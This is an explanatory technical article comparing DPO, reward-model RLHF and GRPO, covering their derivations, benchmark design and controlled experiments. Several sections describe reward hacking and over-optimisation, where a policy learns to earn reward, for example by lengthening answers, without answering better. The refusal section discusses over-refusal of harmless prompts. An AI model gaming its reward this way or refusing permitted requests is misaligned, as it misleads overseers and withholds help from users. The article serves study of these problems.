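# DPO, reward-model RLHF and GRPO compared: what controlled experiments show about capability and refusals

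## Three fine-tuning recipes and what a fair comparison must hold fixed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods for fine-tuning large language models. Developers use them to turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, works through problems and declines some requests. RLHF is the oldest, dating to at least 2017, and OpenAI applied it to general instruction following in 2022. DPO followed in 2023 and GRPO in 2024. The papers behind them used different data and different tests, so their published scores are hard to compare. Several research groups have since run controlled experiments that vary the method but keep the model, the data or the reward the same.

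A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, a stage called pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows, in which the model learns to imitate example answers word by word. The three recipes come next and require much less compute and data than pre-training. OpenAI reported in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its own fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, and argued that such training mostly draws out abilities the model already has.

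Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score and adjusts. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A reward is a number that rates an answer. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A reward model is a separate model trained on such pairs to score any answer. A verifiable reward comes instead from a rule or checker, such as a program that checks whether the final number is right.

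The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training, and the KL penalty grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from the reference model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A policy that drifts too far produces text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, and it may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

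### The three recipes

Researchers had tried RLHF on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries before OpenAI applied it to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used for SFT on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the policy answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used the scores to adjust the policy. PPO limits the size of each update and uses a second network to predict the expected reward. The team also saw scores fall on some standard language tests, a decline it called an "alignment tax".

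Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO in May 2023 as a simplification of RLHF. They showed mathematically that a policy can pursue the same KL-limited goal by learning directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model and without generating answers during training. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert credits DPO and related methods above all with making this kind of training more accessible, because they need less compute and are easier to get working.

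The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024). It is a variant of PPO that drops the second network, which is typically about as large as the policy and uses a lot of memory. Instead, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in DeepSeek's first runs) and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The method became widely known a year later through DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

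### Three choices under each name

In practice, DPO, reward-model RLHF and GRPO each combine three choices. The first is the update rule, which determines how a score or preference changes the model's weights. The second is the source of reward, which can be human preferences used directly, a reward model, or a checker. The third is whether the model trains offline, on answers collected beforehand, or online, on answers sampled from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* similarly splits each method into data source, reward function and algorithm.

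How the recipes are grouped depends on the criterion. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, puts RLHF and DPO in one "lane" because both train against learned human preferences, and puts training against a program in another. Grouping the recipes by whether they train on newly generated answers instead puts PPO and GRPO together and leaves DPO separate.

GRPO has served as the update rule with several different sources of reward. The first GRPO runs used a reward model trained on judgements of whether answers were correct, although most people now associate GRPO with automatic checkers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, used rules for accuracy and format instead. Its developers avoided a neural reward model because they had found that it "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, according to a passage quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research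 Trajectories* (2026). Reward hacking means that the policy learns to score well without answering well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that R1's final stage brought back reward models, for helpfulness and safety.

DPO has also been run with different sources of answers and preference labels. In the online version described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the current policy writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the DPO update uses the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. The cycle then repeats with new answers. A language model can also do the labelling, an approach that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) attributes to Guo and colleagues. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025)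 ran DPO offline, online and at points between, refreshing the model that writes the answers every 5 to 100 updates. They used a maths checker and a reward model, and ran GRPO with both rewards too. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed that PPO also works with a checker.

| Bundle | Update rule | Source of reward | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model RLHF, usual form | PPO | Reward model | Online | Ouyang and colleagues |
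| DPO, usual form | DPO | Human preferences | Offline | Rafailov and colleagues |
| GRPO, usual form | GRPO | Checker | Online | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
| DPO with a checker | DPO | Checker | Offline | *DeepSeekMath* |
| Online DPO | DPO | Reward model or checker | Online | Lanchantin and colleagues |
| GRPO with a reward model | GRPO | Reward model | Online | *DeepSeekMath* |
| PPO with a checker | PPO | Checker | Online | Yin and colleagues |

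When GRPO beats DPO at mathematics, the update rule may therefore be irrelevant to the result. GRPO may have done better because it trained on newly generated answers marked by a checker, while DPO trained on stored answers marked by people.

### How researchers measure capability

Mathematics is the easiest skill to score, usually by the share of final answers that match the reference answer. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems in its test set, and MATH500 has 500 problems sampled from a larger set of competition questions. Scores also depend on the marking program. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) reports that one model with 3 billion parameters scored 10.69% on GSM8K when its answers had to follow a strict format, and 62.9% when the program searched for the number more flexibly. A method that taught only the format would therefore greatly raise the strict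 score without improving the model's arithmetic.

Two kinds of test measure instruction following. IFEval, which Google researchers published in 2023, contains about 540 prompts with requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests, and another language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model to produce a win rate. Judges tend to favour long answers, so researchers usually quote AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this statistically; Arena-Hard has an optional correction for length and formatting. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as their main judge, while Lanchantin and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4, so their win rates are not comparable.

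### Three behaviours called refusal

The word "refusal" covers three behaviours, and only two of them are desirable.

When OpenAI released InstructGPT, it described getting a model to reliably refuse harmful requests as an open research problem. InstructGPT was easier to misuse because it followed instructions. HarmBench, from 2024, collects several hundred requests for help with things like weapons and cyberattacks, and uses a classifier to judge whether the model complied. StrongREJECT, from the same year, has 313 forbidden prompts and also grades how specific and convincing the reply is, because a model can agree to help and then produce nothing useful. Results are usually summarized as the harmful response rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. Lower is safer, although a model that refused every request, harmful or not, would get a perfect score.

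Such a score would hide over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench applies the same idea on a larger scale, with about 80,000 machine-written prompts and a harder subset of roughly 1,000. Refusals of safe or unsafe prompts are harder to count than they seem, because a yes-or-no count has no good category for a partial answer. Some researchers want models to give such answers to risky requests, meeting the need behind the request while leaving out the harmful detail, a proposal that *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) covers in its survey of the field.

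The remaining behaviour is declining a question that has no answer, such as a maths problem that omits a necessary fact. Refusing is correct here, for reasons unrelated to safety. Training can make these refusals less frequent. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that one 7-billion-parameter model declined 30% of unanswerable maths problems before reinforcement fine-tuning and 8% afterwards.

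*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) suggests that refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety are partly the same disposition. It used 213 closely matched sets of four prompts to compare what happens inside models during each type of refusal, and found a common component along with others specific to each type. Training on one kind of refusal could therefore affect another, but we can't assume that it will.

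### What a controlled comparison holds fixed

The first thing to hold fixed is the starting model, because it determines how much there is to gain or lose. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested published reasoning models under uniform conditions. It found that reinforcement learning had produced little or no statistically significant improvement in models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked answers, but had improved base models more. The starting model also matters for refusals, because a model without safety training has few to lose. Model size should be held fixed too. Li found that the methods ranked differently at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

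If the prompts or the reward change along with the update rule, a gain they cause can be mistaken for an effect of the rule. Yin and colleagues used PPO in every run and varied only the prompts and the reward. Replacing maths prompts with chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.3 to 61.2 when the reward model stayed the same. On a fixed set of general-knowledge questions, replacing the checker with the reward model raised the score by 12.7 points.

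Compute is harder to equalise, because there is no single right way to do it. Online methods must generate answers as they train, so they use more compute for the same number of updates. Li's reinforcement learning runs each took two GPUs, while the offline runs each took one. Methods also learn at different speeds. In *DeepSeekMath*, a simple method that imitates only the model's own correct answers did about as well offline as online early in training, but the online version did clearly better later, so a short experiment would have missed the difference. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) deals with this by training each model until its scores level off, which took about 1,000 steps and 8,000 GPU-hours for a 14-billion-parameter model. This shows which method eventually scores highest, but not which one a developer with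 a small budget should choose.

Tuning effort is easy to overlook, and researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. A method with a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each training step) can lose even if it is the better method. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, compares the two at three learning rates, using the KL setting that worked best for each method. The new method led by 5.4 to 8.0 points at all three rates. Choosing the best point in a training run is also a form of tuning, and *DyJR* (2026) warns that choosing it by benchmark score can bias results upward. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided this in their instruction-following runs by choosing it based on reward over a separate set of prompts.

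Finally, a fair comparison must account for chance. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same model gets different scores on the same test. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The problem was worst on AIME 2024, a competition set of only 30 problems, where one more correct answer raises the score by over three points. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs, but this doesn't remove the effect of luck in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining a model and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices, caused about twice as much variation as sampling did. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with an identical reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have suggested either a positive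 or a negative effect.

Even results from several seeds can mislead if a bug keeps the seeds from taking effect. Li later found that a data-loading bug had made supervised and preference-training runs with different seeds come out identical. After a fix and repeat runs, the rankings held, but the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points. With that standard deviation and three runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a three-point lead could still be luck.

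## How reward-model RLHF and DPO work

Reward-model RLHF and DPO share a goal: a policy whose answers earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, both look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

on average over the prompts. The expectation is the average reward r of the answers that π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the natural logarithm of π's probability divided by the reference model's. If the two models give every answer the same probability, it is zero. The number β sets the price of moving, so a large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small β lets it chase reward.

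### The best policy for a given reward

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Moving the penalty inside the average leaves the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

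where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then equals the KL divergence of π from $\pi^*$, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence falls to zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself: multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale.

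Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 0.5, the better answer's weight is 0.5 × exp(2) = 3.69 and the other's is 0.5. After rescaling, the better answer has a probability of 0.88. Raising it further would increase the penalty more than the reward. Always giving the better answer would bring a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.35, or 0.65, compared with 0.72 for the policy at 0.88. With β = 0.1, the better answer's optimal probability would be above 0.9999.

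Under this formula, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the answers' probabilities, because the rescaling cancels it. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

No one can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error, while DPO rearranges the formula so that Z(x) drops out.

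### Learning a reward from comparisons

RLHF first needs a reward, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. To turn comparisons into scores, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

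Scores of 2 and 1 mean that people prefer the first answer 73% of the time, as do scores of 102 and 101. Equal scores mean an even split. The model thus treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared scale. Such disagreement is common. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of word probabilities. Its loss for one preference pair is

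$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\right)$$

A reward model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.693. The loss is 0.313 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.313 if it scores 1 point lower. Training to reduce this loss over many pairs therefore raises the scores of the answers people preferred relative to those they rejected.

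For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in many overlapping comparisons. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved this and saved compute. OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model of that size could be unstable. Since only the differences between scores matter, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

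### Raising the reward with PPO

PPO uses the reward model's scores to make high-scoring answers more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

Each round begins with a batch of new answers from the current policy. Generating text is slow, so PPO makes several passes of updates over the same batch. The risk is that the policy changes so much during these passes that the old answers no longer show how it behaves. PPO therefore tracks a ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word): its probability under the policy now, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. With ρ for this ratio and A for the token's advantage, PPO maximises the average of

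$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2. With that value, if a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it and turned out better than expected, the objective rewards raising its probability only up to 0.12. If the token turned out worse than expected, the objective rewards lowering its probability only down to 0.08. Taking the minimum removes the effect of clipping when the policy has moved the wrong way, for example by making a good token less likely, so the full correction applies.

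On seven robotics tasks with three seeds each, PPO with this clipping averaged a normalised score of 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead scored 0.74, and a version with neither scored −0.39, worse than random behaviour on average. The KL penalty in that experiment measured the distance from the policy's previous version. In RLHF, clipping still restrains each round, but a separate KL penalty restrains the policy's drift from the frozen reference model over the whole run. InstructGPT's training subtracted this penalty from the reward at every token.

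PPO computes the advantage A using a second network, the value network, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. If the network predicts 0.6 after the first sentence and the finished answer earns 0.9, the tokens after that sentence get an advantage of about +0.3. Without this prediction, answers would look good or bad according to how easy the prompt was. The value network trains alongside the policy to reduce its squared prediction error. OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's value network from the reward model.

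A standard RLHF run therefore needs four models: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed ordinary pre-training updates into the PPO updates to reverse the drop in scores on standard language tests, so InstructGPT was trained on more than the objective above.

### Over-optimising the reward model

Training pushes the policy toward whatever outputs the reward model scores highest, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. As training continues, reward hacking can account for a growing share of the gain in estimated reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term over-optimisation for pushing the estimated reward so far that the true reward falls.

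Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of labels. The study therefore used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the preference data, a second reward model trained on those labels, and the policy optimised the second model. The researchers could then check the gold score at any point. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and then declined. Writing d for that square root, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning is

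$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where R is the gain in gold score and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. On a curve of this form, the gain disappears entirely at e ≈ 2.7 times the distance d of the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. A developer watching only the trained reward model's score could pass the peak without noticing. The constants varied smoothly with the reward model's size, but less cleanly with the amount of preference data, so the study offers no simple rule for how many labels would prevent the decline.

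Length is the best-known example of a feature that a policy can exploit. If people chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, the reward model can learn to score longer answers higher. The policy then gains reward by writing more, whether or not the extra text helps. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which studied three datasets, found that RLHF relies "to a surprising extent" on making answers longer, and questioned how much of PPO's reported improvement was real. Rafailov and colleagues found the same bias in GPT-4 as a judge, which preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did unless the prompt also asked it to consider conciseness.

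### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Read this way, any policy implies a reward. An answer that the policy favours more than the reference model does has a high implicit reward, and one that it favours less has a low one. The unknown Z(x) remains, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

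$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the policy's implicit rewards in place of a separate model's scores. DPO therefore needs two models, the policy and the reference model, while PPO needs four. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

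The gradient, the direction in which a change of weights alters the loss fastest, shows what each update does. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\left(\hat r_{\text{rejected}}-\hat r_{\text{chosen}}\right)\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)\right)$$

Because training moves against the gradient, the bracket at the end pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. The σ factor is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the wrong ordering. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and reference model are identical, and approaches zero as the implicit rewards favor the chosen answer more strongly. Pairs that the policy still gets wrong therefore have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this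 weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate. The factor β scales the update. It also scales the implicit rewards, so with a smaller β the policy must move further from the reference model before the σ factor approaches zero.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. For example, if β = 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 10, the difference is 8, which β scales to 0.8. The loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.371, although the chosen answer is only about 14% as likely as before. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, an effect called likelihood displacement.

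DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for true quality. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, and the curve from the reward-model study fitted the results well. Correcting for length in the training loss did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones.

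### When the two have the same optimum

Rafailov and colleagues' derivation makes DPO and RLHF equivalent only under ideal conditions. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model with a single underlying reward. The policy must be flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$, and the reward model flexible enough to represent the true reward. The preference data must be plentiful enough and cover the answers a policy might give, and training must reach the minimum of each loss. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods reach the best possible policy under these conditions.

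The assumption of a single reward is doubtful when many people supply the labels. If half of them prefer brief answers and half prefer detailed ones, the fitted scores rate both kinds equally, which matches no labeller's preference. Reward-model RLHF and DPO both rely on this assumption, so the problem doesn't favour either method.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence also requires a reference model that is not too strongly biased towards the rejected answer. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is a reference model that makes the rejected answer 7.4 times as likely as the chosen one. Beyond this limit, even $\pi^*$ gives the rejected answer the higher probability, and Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then have different objectives. That conclusion conflicts with Shi and colleagues' proof, which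 needs no such condition. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO's loss is lowest exactly where its log-probability ratios match those of $\pi^*$, however bad the reference model is. The example is better taken as a warning about both methods, since Yang and colleagues agree that RLHF would also favour the rejected answer.

Limited data is a more serious problem for the equivalence. When each pair has only one label, DPO can keep lowering its loss by endlessly widening the gap between the two answers. Fisch and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, showed that this drives DPO's implicit rewards towards infinity and often leaves even the chosen answers with almost no probability.

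*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that reward-model RLHF and DPO have the same optimum for any amount of data, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and the policy can represent DPO's solution. The theorem compares the methods only with each other, so with poor data both could arrive at the same poor policy. It also raises a puzzle, because a reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond what is in the data, so training one and then sampling new answers should gain nothing.

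Swamy and colleagues then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used the DPO update throughout, with the same starting model and settings, and changed only the training pairs. The offline version used the stored human preferences. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human preferences picked the best and worst. Online training did clearly better across three seeds, contrary to the theorem, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail in practice.

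### Stored answers cover too little

One possible explanation is the coverage of the stored data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the stored data compares only A with B. A policy with probabilities of 0.60, 0.03 and 0.37 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.02, 0.001 and 0.979, because A is 20 times as likely as B in both. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the policy for giving answer C almost every time. In RLHF, a policy that did so would sample C during training, so the reward model would score C and the KL penalty would apply.

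Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this formally in *The Importance of Online Data*. DPO can be guaranteed to find the best policy only under global coverage, which means that no possible policy gives any answer more than some fixed multiple of the probability that the data source gives it. Online RLHF needs this only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, because its KL penalty keeps the trained policy within that limit. A DPO policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be infinite, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

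RLHF is only partly protected, because its reward model wasn't trained on any comparison involving C either. C's score may therefore be badly wrong, and over-optimisation begins with errors like that. Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid, which trains on stored pairs with DPO but measures the KL penalty on fresh answers. It beat DPO on Reddit summaries in both win rate and KL divergence. However, Swamy and colleagues note that such a penalty does not completely close the gap with online methods. In their experiment, the offline and online versions used the same form of regularisation and still differed. Coverage is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

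### The policy cannot represent the best answer pattern

A language model has billions of weights, but there are vastly more possible answers, so it can't set each answer's probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that if none of the policies the model can represent implies the true reward, DPO fits the closest reward that one of them does imply. Which reward is closest depends on which answers the dataset compares most often.

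Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People usually prefer A, so DPO raises θ, and B, the best answer, becomes less likely. With β = 1 and no other comparisons, the probabilities become about 0.67 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.24 for C, and the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.85. More data of the same kind would not help. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ and raise the average reward, and so would DPO if most comparisons were between A and B.

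The one-number policy is an extreme case that shows this failure can happen, but not how often it does. Gopalan and colleagues also tested a correction, AuxDPO, on Llama 3.1 8B. Training on a public set of general preferences raised the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. This suggests that DPO can be improved considerably, but the experiment did not include RLHF.

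DPO's policy may also be harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while DPO's policy has to encode the same preferences one token at a time, which requires accounting at each token for how every possible continuation would turn out. Swamy and colleagues consider this difference in difficulty between judging and writing answers the best explanation for their result. In their experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did.

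Shi and colleagues also find that a separate reward model can learn from less data than DPO. In their two-token task, the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error shrinks in proportion to d/n, while a reward model's can shrink in proportion to k log(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the errors are about 1,000/n for DPO and 69/n for the reward model, ignoring constants. The proof relies on a reward-model fitting method that is designed to exploit the small number of relevant features and is not used in standard training. Still, when they trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit one as data became scarce.

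### The reward model is wrong

So far the failures have mostly favoured RLHF, but RLHF has a weakness that DPO avoids. Whatever the reward model gets wrong, PPO goes on to optimise. If the policy can represent $\pi^*$ but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO can learn the best policy directly from the comparisons while RLHF pursues the wrong target. Shi and colleagues work out all four combinations, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

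| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Equal if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

They also checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. Online DPO won when they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and it won again when they weakened both. Shi and colleagues attribute that last result to how weak this particular reward model was. Real projects usually have both an imperfect policy and an imperfect reward model, and the theory does not predict a winner in that case.

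## How GRPO works

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but replaces the value network with the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* says this saves memory and avoids training a network that is hard to train, because the reward model normally scores only the finished answer while the value network must predict that score at every token.

### From a group of answers to an update

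For each prompt x, the current policy writes G answers, y₁ to y_G, and a reward model or checker gives each one a reward. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution is penalised as much as the mistake. DeepSeek also tried scoring each reasoning step. In that version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

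GRPO then maximises the average of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\left[\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\right)-\beta D_{i,t}\right]$$

Here |y_i| is the answer's length in tokens, ρ is PPO's ratio of new to old token probability, and D is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model. GRPO subtracts the KL penalty from the objective instead of from the reward, so the penalty doesn't affect the advantages. DeepSeek's first runs used a KL coefficient of β = 0.04 and made only one update per batch of answers. Every ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping had no effect in those runs. It can have an effect when later updates reuse the same answers.

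Suppose the policy answers a maths question eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}=+1.73,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}=-0.58$$

The update makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. Right answers get larger advantages when they are rarer. One right answer in eight would get +2.65, while each of seven right answers would get only +0.38.

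If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy then learns nothing from the question, even though generating the eight answers used compute. This problem is called advantage collapse.

### Two biases and three corrections

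Dividing by length spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens. In the example, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.0058 per token, and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short right answers over long ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this may explain part of the growth in answer length during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, which many people had taken as a sign of better reasoning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar pattern with a simpler training method, where learning from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than learning from right answers alone. Liu and colleagues also found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's original formula does not include it.

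Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. Without the division, the absolute advantages add up to 1.75 for a question with one right answer in eight and 4 for a question with four, so the harder question has 44% as much weight as the easier one. With the division, it has 66%. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because very hard and very easy questions gain weight relative to the rest. The bias may not be harmful, and Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, consider the value of this scaling an open question.

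Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", as a correction. It removes both divisions, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. They compared it with GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using maths questions and a checker. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with accuracy similar to GRPO's.

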